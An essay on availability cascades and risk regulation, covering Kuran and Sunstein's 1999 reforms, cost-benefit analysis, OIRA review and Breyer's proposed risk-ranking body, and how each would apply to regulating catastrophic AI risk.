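# Protecting AI regulation from waves of alarm without neglecting unprecedented catastrophes

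## Availability cascades and the basic terms of risk regulation

Risk regulation is the body of law through which governments limit dangers to life, health and the environment. It covers pesticides, air travel, industrial waste and, more recently, artificial intelligence. An availability cascade is a self-reinforcing spread of belief in which a claim, often about a danger, seems more plausible the more often people repeat it in public. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein named the process in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), an article in the *Stanford Law Review*. They argued that cascades had pushed American governments into expensive action against small dangers. Their leading examples were the Love Canal waste dump and Alar, a chemical used on apples. They also proposed reforms to slow cascades.

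### How a cascade forms

Availability cascades build on the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described. People judge how likely an event is by how easily they can think of an instance. Someone who knows several people with AIDS will tend to overestimate how common the disease is, while someone who knows nobody with it will tend to underestimate it. Vivid cases influence people more than statistics do. They therefore underestimate deaths from heart disease, strokes and asthma, which get little publicity, and greatly overestimate deaths from accidents and electrocution, which get a lot. Kuran and Sunstein do not treat the shortcut as stupid, because a person with no data and little time may have no better option than to go by what comes to mind.

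In laboratory experiments on the availability heuristic, people are studied separately. In ordinary life, what comes to mind about a distant or technical danger depends mostly on what other people say about it, and they say it for two kinds of reasons.

One reason people believe something is dangerous is that they learned it from somebody else. Suppose Ames says that an abandoned waste dump is dangerous. Barr has reservations but no information of his own, so he goes along with Ames. Cotton would have dismissed Ames alone as silly, but he starts to take the claim seriously because two people believe it. Douglas sees three worried people and accepts the claim without thinking further. Entin decides that all his friends cannot be wrong. None of the five has behaved irrationally, but the only evidence for their belief is still whatever Ames had at the start. Kuran and Sunstein call this an informational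 cascade. It requires that most people have little first-hand knowledge and that some are easier to persuade than others, so that the early believers can persuade the later ones.

The other reason is reputation. An official who thinks a chemical spill is harmless may still speak gravely about it, because she doesn't want to look weak on the environment if opinion turns against her. Keeping quiet is also easier, because when nearly everyone seems alarmed, only doubters have to justify themselves at length. The result is a reputational cascade, in which each person who goes along makes it harder for the next to dissent.

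In practice the two combine. Imagine that A and B sincerely believe in a danger and that C, who does not, pretends to agree. D then sees three believers, though there are only two, and becomes sincerely alarmed. What she says adds to the frightening talk that the next person will easily recall. Kuran and Sunstein cite an experiment by Solomon Asch to show how much one open dissenter can matter. Asch asked people to match the lengths of lines that plainly differed. By their account, a third of the subjects gave wrong answers when his confederates in the group all did so, but fewer than one in a hundred did when a single confederate disagreed with the others. People judging an unfamiliar technology, unlike Asch's subjects, cannot see the right answer for themselves.

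Some people understand how cascades work and try to start them on purpose. Kuran and Sunstein call them availability entrepreneurs, a label they apply both to environmental campaigners and to companies that publicise absurd damages awards. Competition between news outlets helps them, because an outlet that stops to check a frightening story loses ground to rivals that don't.

A cascade ends when nobody gains by changing what they say in public. The resulting opinion can outlast the evidence for it, because someone who learns it is wrong gains little by speaking up alone. It can also collapse quickly, because it rests on so little information. The same facts can support very different settled opinions, depending on how the discussion began. Kuran and Sunstein use this to make sense of why nuclear power is widely accepted in France and feared in the United States. In *Precautions against What?*,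 Sunstein (2005) adds that when people try to be cautious, they often guard against the risks that availability has made salient, regardless of how large those risks are.

### Errors in both directions

The claim that spreads in an availability cascade can be true. Kuran and Sunstein say that cascades can do good by shaking people out of apathy about a problem that many have noticed privately but few have mentioned. One of their examples is second-hand smoke. In the 1970s, a person who asked a smoker to move risked an angry or condescending reply, and no individual could change that custom alone, but campaigners did. Kuran and Sunstein add that many Americans then came to exaggerate the danger, so a single cascade may correct one error and then produce the opposite one.

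An unavailability cascade is the reverse process, in which a real danger drops out of public discussion and people neglect it. The 1999 article uses the term in a slightly wider sense. Whenever one view spreads, the opposing view becomes harder to hear, and those who hold it begin to doubt themselves. If the spreading view is that all is well, warnings disappear. The article gives the example of rape on a university campus. If people treat women who report it with contempt, fewer women report it, the crime looks rarer than it is, and the next victim has even less reason to come forward. The article also considers a case in which global warming is serious but anyone who stresses it gets treated as a fanatic. People who agree will hide their view, and the critical mass for action will form late. A footnote adds that errors of this type can account for large numbers of premature deaths.

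The article is still lopsided, since its three opening case studies are all scares that its authors consider exaggerated, while neglected dangers appear only in a footnote and a few short illustrations. Some of this imbalance is probably due to the evidence available. Historians can study the headlines, statutes and costs that a scare produces, but they have very little to examine when a danger is neglected until it causes harm.

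Readers can easily take one half of the argument and ignore the other. In *Availability Cascades*, a post in his newsletter, the technology investor Marc Andreessen calls the paper and its idea the most important he has come across in twenty years. Above that he places H. L. Mencken's remark that practical politics keeps the public alarmed with hobgoblins, most of them imaginary. Someone worried about a real hazard that nobody dares to mention could cite the same paper just as fairly. If a fear spread by cascade, the number of people who share it is poor evidence for it, but the fear could still be correct.

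Kuran and Sunstein also list traits that make people more or less willing to tolerate a risk. People tolerate a danger less when it is new, poorly understood, irreversible or hard to control. They tolerate it more when the harm lies in the future, when they cannot say who the victims will be, and when there have been no past accidents. A catastrophe from advanced AI could have all of these traits, so we cannot predict from psychology alone whether the public will fear it too much or too little.

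### Cost-benefit analysis, OIRA and insulation

Cost-benefit analysis compares a rule's expected gains and losses, in money as far as possible. In the United States, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) supervises the practice. Under OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025), agencies should assess the costs and benefits of the rule they intend to issue and of its alternatives, including not regulating. The detailed method is in a manual, Circular A-4, which changes with politics. OMB issued a new version in 2023, but *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records that OMB rescinded it in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version.

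To include deaths in the sum, analysts use the value of a statistical life, which is the total amount a group of people would pay for small reductions in risk that add up to one fewer expected death. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to eliminate a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, the value is $10 million. This figure is not meant as the worth of a particular person. Much of the evidence comes from wages, because workers demand extra pay for dangerous jobs. *Risk Perceptions* (1991), an article in the policy magazine *Regulation*, put that extra pay at over $100 billion a year in total. Kuran and Sunstein point out that wages respond to the dangers workers perceive, so a cascade that distorts perception will also distort pay and any value of life estimated from it.

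The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, or OIRA, is the part of OMB that reviews major federal rules. It has overseen risk regulation since 1981, when Reagan was president. According to Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules*, OIRA examines an agency's analysis of costs and benefits and also tries to ensure that the agency's policy reflects the president's priorities. OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) classes a rule as economically significant if it will affect the economy by at least $100 million a year or materially harm such things as jobs, public health or the environment. A review typically takes about two and a half months, according to *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews, 2026), a survey of regulation from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that campaigns against many regulations.

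Insulation means arrangements that let officials decide without yielding at once to public, political or industry pressure. Kuran and Sunstein wanted more of it, partly so that regulators could work on serious dangers that the public was ignoring. OIRA review does not automatically provide it, since an office can resist public alarm and still yield to the president. Shapiro, in *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, criticises a memo under which officials need not quantify certain benefits of deregulation, such as greater private freedom. He thinks it formalises the idea that OIRA is above all an arm of the President. He also mentions decisions by presidents of both parties that ignored unwelcome analysis, so the problem is older than the memo.

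Attenuation is the weakening of a risk signal as it passes through institutions, so that a real danger gets too little response. For example, an engineer might report that a safety test failed in a worrying way, her manager's summary might mention "some anomalies", and the minister's briefing might leave the matter out. This can happen without anyone lying and without a public cascade. Attenuation can therefore occur inside a very well insulated body, and insulation may even make attenuation harder for outsiders to notice.

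### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Cost-benefit analysis requires probabilities, so its usefulness depends on how much is known about them. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, traces the distinction between risk and uncertainty to 1921, when the economists John Maynard Keynes and Frank Knight separately insisted on it.

In a situation of risk, people can name the outcomes and put a probability on each. Collisions between cars and deer are an example. Kuran and Sunstein report that 500,000 of them occurred in the United States in 1996 and killed 100 people, or about one death for every 5,000 collisions, a rate that an insurer can work with.

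Under bounded uncertainty, we know only that the probability lies within a range. *‘We simply do not know’* describes this as Knightian uncertainty within a band. For example, if testers try 1,000 times to make an AI system give dangerous instructions and fail every time, a statistician can say with 95% confidence that the true success rate is below about 0.3%, provided real attacks resemble the tests. But the tests cannot show whether the rate is 0.2% or one in a million.

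Under Knightian uncertainty, outcomes can be named but not assigned probabilities. In Keynes's words, "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". Many people would put the loss of human control over an advanced AI system in this category, because they can describe the event in detail but have no past cases from which to calculate a frequency. Others do assign probabilities to it, and the disagreement is partly about method. *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, an online essay, explains that the two sides misunderstand each other because some people report their own estimate of an unprecedented event directly, while others think the method behind any such estimate could never justify it.

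With ignorance, even the list of possible outcomes is incomplete. When manufacturers began to sell chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants in the 1930s, nobody had listed damage to the ozone layer as a possible harm; chemists first proposed it in 1974. Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, thinks that generative AI is largely a case of ignorance, because companies release complex systems into societies whose workings are poorly understood. She argues that rules based on risk management cannot prevent harms that no one could have foreseen.

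### The break-even formula

Analysts who lack a probability can turn the question round and ask how likely a harm must be for a rule to repay its cost. This is break-even analysis. If a catastrophe has a certain chance of happening each year without the rule, the rule's expected yearly saving is that chance, times the loss, times the share of the risk that the rule removes. Setting the saving equal to the cost and rearranging gives:

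**required yearly probability = yearly cost of the rule / (loss × share of the risk removed)**

In an invented example, a safety rule costs $2 billion a year, including the value of the useful products it delays. The catastrophe would kill a million people, a loss of $10 trillion at $10 million a life. If the rule removes a tenth of the risk, its benefits cover its cost when the yearly chance of catastrophe is at least 0.2% ($2 billion divided by $1 trillion), or 1 in 500. If it removes half of the risk, 1 in 2,500 is enough. If it removes only a hundredth, the chance must be at least 1 in 50. Whether the rule is justified therefore depends as much on how well it would work as on how likely the disaster is. Arguments about AI tend to focus on the likelihood, though the rule's effectiveness may be just as uncertain.

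The formula is most useful under bounded uncertainty. Suppose informed people agree that the yearly chance lies between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. The rule that removes half of the risk then passes anywhere in that range, and the one that removes a hundredth fails everywhere in it. The threshold for the version that removes a tenth falls inside the range, so the result depends on where in the range the true chance lies. Under full Knightian uncertainty, there is no probability to compare with the threshold, which is one reason some theorists turn to maximin, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under ignorance, nobody can estimate the loss. The formula also treats a sure cost of $1 billion as equal to a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $1 trillion, and a society may reasonably object to that.

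### The problem with a filter

Peer review, cost-benefit tests and insulated officials all filter public alarm before it becomes law, and they may stop true alarms as well as false ones. For a waste dump or a pesticide, scientists can later measure the harm and find out whether the alarm was true, and officials can then adjust the filter. Before an unprecedented AI catastrophe, there is no past accident to support either a sound warning or a baseless one, and afterward the correction may be of little use. Advice to governments tends to fall near one of two poles. *Radical Optionality*, the Berkman Klein Center's announcement of a talk at Harvard, describes them as "we don't know enough; do nothing" and "we know enough; regulate today". Each position accepts the risk of one error, ignoring a true alarm or acting on a false one, to avoid the other, and nobody yet has the data to say which error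 is more common or more harmful.

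## The case for slowing regulation with cost-benefit analysis and peer review

Kuran and Sunstein believed that a government could resist false alarms without deciding in advance to distrust every alarm. Their argument is mostly about time, because a cascade can create demand for a new law within months, and checking the original claim may take longer. Officials should therefore set up checks before the next scare and commit to using them. The US Constitution already provides some, they note, because a bill must pass two chambers and can still be vetoed. Part V of their article proposes further checks. These were designed with pesticides and waste dumps in mind, and some suit AI much better than others.

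### Checks on what the public hears

Product disparagement laws let producers sue people who spread false claims about their goods. Twelve American states had passed such laws by the time of the article, mainly to protect perishable foods. In the best-known case, Texas beef producers sued the television host Oprah Winfrey and lost, apparently because nobody could show that she had said anything she knew to be false. The laws don't cover jokes either, so a car advertisement that called emus "the pork of the future" was legal under them even though it hurt demand for emu meat.

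These laws act at the start of a cascade by making it expensive to tell the first lie. The usual remedy for false speech is more speech, but Kuran and Sunstein doubt that this works once a cascade is under way, because anyone who defends the product risks their reputation. They admit that the threat of a lawsuit could also silence people who know of real dangers, and that more people might die as a result. They conclude that the laws seem at least as likely to do good as harm.

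An AI version would let a company sue anyone who knowingly lied about the dangers of its models. It would probably achieve little, because most warnings about AI catastrophe are predictions, and nobody can know that a prediction is false. It could do real damage by deterring true warnings, because the people best placed to give them are often employees, who have the most to fear from a company's lawyers. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, instead forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their own models, so it works against an unavailability cascade.

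In peer review, informed outsiders examine the science behind an agency's proposed rule. They can discover that a cascade started from one weak study that many worried people are repeating. Kuran and Sunstein think that early, well-publicised reviews might have contained the scares over Love Canal and Alar. AI has two close counterparts. One is independent model evaluation, in which testers from outside the company, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, measure what a model can do. The other is the International AI Safety Report, in which a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio summarises the research on AI risks. Both can correct a false belief about AI, but neither examines a particular rule before it takes effect, as Kuran and Sunstein wanted peer reviewers to do.

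They also proposed a public website, the Risk Information Site, that would list risks with a probability, or a range of probabilities, for each. The top layer would be simple enough for a high-school student, with more technical layers underneath. Where scientists disagreed, the site would present both sides, and where no credible tests existed, somebody would quickly run new ones. They preferred a private operator like *Consumer Reports* because a government site would have more trouble staying out of party politics.

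The site would weaken an informational cascade by giving people information other than their neighbours' fears. It would weaken a reputational cascade by publishing anonymous polls next to ordinary ones, so that doubters could see how many others privately agreed with them. MIT's AI Risk Repository does part of the first job. It collects hundreds of risks from published frameworks and sorts them by cause and subject, but it does not give their likelihoods. The polls would be easier to provide, because anonymous surveys of AI researchers and company staff could reveal hidden worry or doubt without any agreement on the underlying science.

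### Checks inside government

Kuran and Sunstein thought Congress especially vulnerable to cascades, because members must answer mass demands to keep their seats and each committee considers only its own subject. They proposed a risk regulation committee with power over both statutes and spending. It would compare dangers, publicise badly spent money and hold hearings after the excitement had faded, so that Congress could "strike when the iron is cold". Lobbyists would certainly put pressure on the committee, but Kuran and Sunstein hoped that published comparisons would make special favours harder to hide. An equivalent committee for AI would have to weigh a proposed AI safety budget against spending on, say, pandemics. Stephen Breyer proposed a central expert group with the same aim inside the executive.

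A cost-benefit mandate slows a cascade by making officials write down what good and what harm a rule will do. One proposed US rule would have required young children to have their own safety seats on planes. Analysts found that it would increase deaths overall because some families would drive instead of flying, and the finding helped defeat the proposal. A similar analysis of an AI rule would have to consider users who switch to a foreign model with weaker safeguards, or patients who wait longer for a useful diagnostic tool. Major federal AI rules would already face such an analysis at the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), but state laws, which include much of the AI legislation in the United States, would not.

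Kuran and Sunstein describe cost-benefit analysis as a source of information and a "common-sensical brake", not something that should settle every decision, and they deny that efficiency is the only legitimate reason to regulate. Congress has considered a much stricter requirement. According to Sinden's *Cass Sunstein’s Cost-Benefit Lite*, a 1995 bill would have blocked any health, safety or environmental rule costing $25 million a year or more unless the agency certified that the benefits justified the costs. The bill passed the House by 271 votes to 141, and its Senate counterpart fell two votes short of overcoming a filibuster. Under such a law, an agency that could not estimate the benefits of a costly rule could not issue it, however worried the agency was about the risk.

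Kuran and Sunstein wanted OIRA to do more than review agencies' calculations. It would set priorities, send out its own fact-finders, check whether frightening studies could be replicated and tell the public when a popular belief was wrong. It would also compare American rules with foreign ones, since a large difference may be a sign that one country has misjudged the risk. In practice, OIRA mostly waits for agencies to send it rules. Economists usually review regulations, but an AI version of the office would need engineers who could rerun a disputed model test themselves.

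As a last check, American judges can strike down an agency's rule if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious", which Kuran and Sunstein read as a demand for plausible evidence that the rule does "more good than harm". A judge can apply this test without deciding whether a cascade produced the rule. In 1980 the Supreme Court required the workplace safety agency to show a "significant" risk before it regulated, and in 1991 an appeals court overturned a ban on asbestos products, partly because the risk in many uses was trivial. A licensing rule for powerful AI models would face the same kind of challenge. Without a past accident as evidence, an agency would struggle to prove a significant risk of catastrophe, so this check would be hardest on rules against unprecedented harms.

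### Dangers the public ignores

Kuran and Sunstein say that their safeguards need not mean either more regulation or less. Analysts found that removing lead from petrol was amply justified, and the article cites research crediting cost-benefit analysis with helping to bring about the American rules on lead and chlorofluorocarbons. Officials better insulated from public alarm could also have moved money from abandoned waste dumps to cancer and asthma. Voters would still be entitled to tolerate some risks less than others of the same size, but they would do so knowing the facts.

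Sunstein (2006) later applied the point to climate change, a danger he thought people were neglecting, in *The Availability Heuristic, Intuitive Cost-Benefit Analysis, and Climate Change*. He argued that the worst harms of warming lie too far ahead for anyone to recall an example, so people will not "see" them until it is too late. Insurance purchases show the same pattern. People on flood plains are much less likely to buy flood insurance if there has been no recent flood, and demand for earthquake insurance jumps after an earthquake and then falls as memories fade. Sunstein expected the United States to act more strongly on climate only after vivid events, such as hurricanes, that people connected with climate change.

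He recognised that availability could not explain everything, because European governments were acting without such events. He suggested that people also weigh costs and benefits intuitively, and that cutting emissions would be unusually expensive for Americans.

The best argument for applying the 1999 reforms to AI is that an office with a duty to look for large neglected risks might respond in time when public pressure will not. Public pressure will come too late if people cannot picture a catastrophe because nothing like it has happened. Sunstein's article also gives a reason not to wait for a vivid accident. Mad cow disease killed about a hundred people in Europe and then turned many Europeans against genetically modified food, which had nothing to do with the disease. An accident with a self-driving car could similarly lead to strict rules for chatbots and none for the systems that worry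 safety researchers most.

### Experiments on frightening risks

Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, tested whether a frightening description makes people ignore probability. They asked 67 Harvard law students how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some students read that the risk was 1 in 100,000 and others that it was 1 in 1,000,000. Half of the four groups also read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful" and ate away at the internal organs. These were the mean payments, with medians in brackets:

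| Risk eliminated | Plain description | Vivid description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $241 ($100) | $250 ($100) |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $59 ($25) | $212 ($200) |

With the plain description, students offered about four times as much to eliminate a risk ten times as large. With the vivid one, the mean offer was nearly the same for both risks, and the median was higher for the smaller risk. At $10 million per statistical life, eliminating a 1-in-1,000,000 chance of death is worth $10. The smallest amount above zero that students could choose was $25, so anyone who wanted to pay something for the smaller risk had to overpay, but that cannot explain a median of $200.

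In a second experiment, Zeckhauser and Sunstein asked students from the same class how much money they would demand to accept a painful but harmless electric shock. The shock was either certain or had a 1% chance of happening, either that day or a year later. For a shock that day, the median demand was $50 whether the shock was certain or had a 1% chance. For a shock a year later, it was $100 if certain and $50 at 1%. The difference between certain and 1% was not significant on either date. The researchers had also expected students to demand more for the delayed shock, because they would have a year to worry about it, but found no significant effect. The groups had only 12 to 23 members, and a few students named enormous sums, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

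The paper describes earlier work by Rottenstreich and Hsee in which the contrast is clearer. Their median participant would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20 and $18 to avoid a 99% chance, but $7 and $10 to avoid the same chances of an electric shock.

Human extinction is an especially vivid image. If the experimental results carry over to AI, people who picture it may demand much the same rules whether they think the chance is 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. For such cases, Zeckhauser and Sunstein recommend OIRA review and a general cost-benefit requirement. They would count relief from fear as a benefit, as when mounted police reassure a street without catching many criminals, but would not let it override everything else. They also note that people who ignore probabilities will do too little about a frightening danger that is likely. The experimenters could tell which way their students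 had erred because they had set the probabilities themselves. Nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe, so the experiments support a check on public fear but don't show that the present fear is too great.

### The 60,000 lives

Kuran and Sunstein support their claim that misplaced alarm does serious harm with studies of what it costs to save a life. Rules on steering columns and space heaters cost $100,000 for each life saved, while rules on certain carcinogens cost well over $10 million. They also cite an estimate that the American government could save 60,000 more lives a year at no extra cost, or save as many as it does now for up to $31 billion less. On these figures, spending money on a trivial danger means that fewer lives are saved elsewhere.

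The best-known comparison of this kind is a 1986 table by John Morrall, an economist at the Office of Management and Budget. *The Cost of Various Risk-Reducing Regulations Per Life Saved* lists steering-column protection as saving 1,300 lives a year at $100,000 each. The most expensive rule on the list comes to $72 billion per life. The law professor Lisa Heinzerling thought these figures had become an urban legend. In *Regulatory costs of mythic proportions*, she pointed out that many of the most expensive rules had never taken effect, often because the agencies had decided the benefits were too small. Morrall had also replaced some official risk estimates with lower ones and reduced the lives saved by 10% for every year before the rule would save them. This discounting shrank the benefit of a workplace arsenic rule from 11.7 lives a year to about 0.35.

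Without these adjustments, she calculated, all but two of the rules cost less than $5 million per life saved. She did not claim that her figures were the correct ones, because the choice between hers and his depends on how much a life saved in thirty years should count today. Morrall (2003), in *Saving Lives*, replied that most of the specific criticism rested on "misrepresentations and mistakes". He extended the work to 76 federal actions and still found wide differences in cost per life saved. Rules on accidents and heart disease saved lives more cheaply than rules on cancer.

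The 60,000 figure comes from separate research by Tammy Tengs and John Graham, who later ran OIRA. Tengs (1995) collected cost estimates for any measure, behavioural or technological, that lowers the chance of premature death, so the data covered vaccinations and advice on smoking as well as regulations. A second study took 185 of these measures and calculated that the same money, spent as effectively as possible, could save 60,200 more lives a year.

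Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, found that 90 of the 185 measures were environmental and that the Environmental Protection Agency had never put 79 of those into effect. Tengs had said that the study assumed no use for only 20 measures. At least 59 of the environmental measures never put into effect must therefore have counted as partly in use, so the study may have reallocated money that nobody was spending. One group of these measures made up the asbestos ban that the appeals court had overturned in 1991. Kuran and Sunstein present that ruling as an example of courts restraining excessive regulation, yet the estimate they use to show the need for restraint appears to count the ban as still in force.

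More than half of the extra lives saved came from medicine, and less than 2% of the benefit came from moving money among the agency's own programmes. It is therefore misleading to present the total as what better regulation could achieve, and Tengs herself said she had not analysed the output of the regulatory system. In *A Response to Lisa Heinzerling's Article*, Tengs (2002) stood by the narrower claim that moving resources to more cost-effective measures would save more lives for the same money. Heinzerling (2002) writes in *Reply to Dr. Tengs’ Response* that Tengs said experts had supplied the estimates of voluntary use, but that she did not say which controls companies had adopted.

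Even with Heinzerling's corrections, the cost of saving a life can differ by a factor of almost fifty between one rule and another, which is a good reason to compare rules. But we can't tell from either set of figures whether a cascade caused the expensive ones. An agency might choose a poor rule because of lobbying, a badly drafted statute or a lack of data, and Kuran and Sunstein call cascades only part of the explanation. So the figures are much better evidence for cost-benefit analysis than for the theory that public alarm makes it necessary.

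### When the experts disagree

The proposed reforms work best where scientists share a method for settling disputes, which even toxicologists can lack. To judge whether a chemical causes cancer, researchers may give very high doses to 500 mice and estimate the effect of low doses on people. Zeckhauser and Sunstein say that one researcher might put the risk at 1 in 1,000,000 and another at 1 in 10,000. Sunstein's own case study of the arsenic rule found that reasonable assumptions could put the benefits anywhere from $13 million to $3.4 billion, far below the costs or far above them. Sinden concludes that in such cases the analysis will favour whoever can hire the best-credentialed economist, and that the numbers will hide the value judgements behind the decision. A defender could reply that such a wide range at least gives officials a reason not to trust anyone's single figure.

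Judging AI risk requires a similar extrapolation, from how a model behaves in tests to how it will behave in the world, with far less experience to go on. The experts are also divided. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for work that underlies modern AI. In 2023 Hinton and Bengio signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, while LeCun dismissed such fears. A small review panel's verdict could depend on which of them the government invited.

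Kuran and Sunstein anticipated some of this in a footnote on peer review, where they say that scientists may go along with popular opinion to protect themselves, and that experts can be more overconfident than ordinary people when events are hard to predict. They suggest keeping reviewers anonymous and choosing people whom other scientists respect. Anonymity helps reviewers who are afraid to disagree, but it doesn't help resolve a sincere dispute between eminent people who already state their views publicly.

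Some of the remedies require more agreement about the danger than others. A cost-benefit test, a website of probabilities and a court's requirement that a risk be significant all need an accepted estimate of the danger, or at least a range narrow enough to decide the case. Peer review requires less agreement, because two reviewers who disagree completely about extinction can still agree on whether a test showed that a model would deceive its users. Hearings after the excitement has passed, anonymous surveys and a list of a rule's likely side effects require hardly any, and a government could use them for AI immediately.

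The larger difficulty is deciding what to do when reviewers disagree. If a rule must pass review before it takes effect, disagreement will block it, most often when the danger is unprecedented. Kuran and Sunstein would commission new tests when evidence is missing, which makes sense for a pesticide. For AI, testers can check whether a model has some of the abilities that a catastrophe would require, but they cannot run an experiment that shows how likely the catastrophe is. Any government that adopted the 1999 scheme for AI would have to decide in advance whether a rule goes ahead when its reviewers remain divided, and Kuran and Sunstein do not explain how to make that decision.

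## The case for a central body that ranks risks

An official who reviews one proposed rule at a time has no reason to ask whether the money would be better spent on a different danger. Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge and later a Supreme Court justice, addressed this problem in his 1993 book *Breaking the Vicious Circle*. He believed that American agencies spent huge sums on trivial risks while neglecting serious ones, and that they would continue to do so until someone had both the job of comparing risks and the authority to act on the comparison.

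### Breyer's diagnosis

Breyer's examples are set out in two reviews of his book, one by Zubler (1994) and one by Stephen Williams, a fellow appeals judge (*Risk Regulations and Its Hazards*, 1995). His first complaint was tunnel vision, in which an agency pursues its own task so zealously that the last small gain in safety costs a great deal. In a New Hampshire case from his own court, a private party had agreed to clean up a waste dump until children could safely eat its soil on 70 days a year. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted another $9.3 million spent so that they could eat it on 245 days. No children lived nearby, nobody was likely to build houses there, and at least half of the chemicals would have evaporated by 2000 anyway.

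He also thought that chance decided which risks agencies worked on. In 1990 the EPA's scientific advisers compared public and expert views of various risks. The public worried a great deal about industrial pollution of rivers and very little about radon, a radioactive gas that can collect in houses. The experts ranked the two in the opposite order. No detailed federal list ranked health and safety risks, so publicity tended to determine which ones agencies addressed.

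The last fault was inconsistency. By Breyer's figures, a rule on fire protection in aircraft cabins cost about $100,000 for each life saved, while one on hazardous waste cost $4.2 billion. These numbers resemble Morrall's, and Heinzerling's objections to his table probably apply to them too. The EPA's proposed rules on sewage sludge are a better example. The agency calculated that they would save one life every five years, but it overlooked that people would burn more waste as a result, which would have killed two people a year. The rules would have caused ten deaths for every life they saved, whichever method of discounting is used.

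Breyer argued that these faults persist because the public, Congress and the agencies reinforce one another's behavior. People judge risks from dramatic stories, such as a cluster of cancers near a waste dump. The United States had 26,000 dumps, and roughly half of all places have an above-average cancer rate, so many dumps were bound to lie near a cluster by coincidence. Congress responds to the resulting fear with strict and inconsistent laws, some of which ban an activity if the agency misses a deadline. The agency must then set a standard using weak science. If a dose causes cancer in 50 of 100 rats, for example, it may assume that a thousandth of the dose causes cancer in 50 of 100,000 people. The result looks arbitrary to outsiders, so they trust the agency less, and Congress demands still stricter rules.

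Kuran and Sunstein later explained how a fear spreads. Breyer's account of the vicious circle gives one reason why government action may fail to calm it, and this could easily happen with AI. If a regulator approves a model after tests whose meaning experts dispute, the approval will not reassure people who were already worried.

### A small group with authority across agencies

Breyer's remedy was a small, centralised group of civil servants who would compare risks across the whole government and coordinate how agencies responded. He imagined something like OIRA, but with more staff, more authority and much more scientific knowledge. Its members would follow a new and prestigious career path through several agencies, so that someone ranking a pesticide against a road hazard might have worked on both. Their jurisdiction would be wide, and Breyer mentioned prenatal care and deforestation in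 Madagascar as matters for the group to consider.

Breyer's foreign model was the Conseil d'État, which is France's highest administrative court and also advises the government. Kessler, in *L'évasion des membres du Conseil d'État vers le secteur privé*, explains that members can take outside posts while keeping their legal ties to the institution, and that many do. The government must consult the Conseil on some draft decisions but need not follow its advice. Breyer's group would similarly depend on its reputation. He pointed out that Americans still trusted the military after losing faith in other public institutions, and he hoped a competent group would slowly earn the same confidence.

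Kessler, however, writes about members who leave for private companies. An AI group with this kind of career path would train the people AI companies want to hire. A member who expected such an offer might hesitate to put a company's main product at the top of the list of risks.

### Elitism, lobbying and values

Breyer had to defend the book at his Supreme Court confirmation hearings in July 1994. According to Zubler, Joe Biden, who chaired the Senate committee, called him "presumptuous and elitist" and was delighted that a judge could not take such policies into court. Breyer's supporters were already trying to improve his image. The Los Angeles Times' *Breyer Digs at Elite Image as Hearings Start* reported that a summer he had spent digging ditches was mentioned three times in the first hour.

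Biden's objection has force, because people who bear a risk have a claim to choose those who decide about it, and Breyer's civil servants would never face an election. Breyer replied that voters have little control at present, because nobody can follow a mass of separate decisions by different agencies. A single group would reduce those decisions to a smaller number of policy choices and publish its criteria, which would make it easier for Congress to object. Zubler adds that every safety rule already puts an implicit value on life. Breyer's reply works only if the group does publish its criteria, so the group can be insulated from political pressure but can't work in secret.

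Zubler worried instead that Breyer never said where the group's authority should end. When people can understand a danger, Zubler would rather give them the facts and let them choose, and he cites evidence that workers judge the risks of their jobs fairly accurately. This approach is sensible for drug labels but much weaker for an AI catastrophe, because bystanders could not decline the risk however well they understood it.

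Breyer blames a mistaken public, a nervous Congress and uncertain science. Williams thought this diagnosis brilliant, except that it almost completely neglected interest groups. If a wasteful rule survives because a company profits from it, better risk calculations will not remove it. Williams doubted that even a clever team of technocrats could neutralise the groups involved, and he thought suitable people would be hard to find. A published ranking might help a little, because it would make a favour to one industry easier to notice. But lobbyists could still influence the information that goes into the ranking, and in AI a few companies hold much of that information.

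A ranking also involves values. Kuran and Sunstein accept that citizens may tolerate some risks less than others of the same size, so a government cannot set its priorities by expected deaths alone. This may explain some of the disagreement over rivers and radon. A person can know that radon kills more people and still object more to a factory that poisons a river, because somebody chose to poison it. The best solution is probably for experts to estimate how likely and how large each harm is, and for elected officials to state openly how much extra weight to give to harms that are imposed on people or cannot be undone.

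### Pierce's larger OIRA

*An Expanded Version of OIRA Can Ensure Democratic Accountability* (Pierce, 2023) revived Breyer's idea thirty years later. OIRA then had about 45 full-time civil servants, mostly economists, lawyers and policy analysts. Like Breyer, Pierce wanted to add scientists from every field that matters to regulation. He also wanted OIRA to review rules from independent agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, which a 2025 presidential order has since required. After a few years, OIRA would check what major rules had achieved. Agencies do these checks badly because they are short of money and dislike admitting mistakes.

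Pierce's main new argument is that polarisation gives each new president an incentive to reverse the last one's policies, and a permanent staff of analysts could tell the president which reversals were unwise. He also answers the charge of elitism more directly than Breyer did, by pointing out that the president can replace OIRA's head at any time. One former head told Pierce in confidence about the "scar" he got from misunderstanding what the president wanted.

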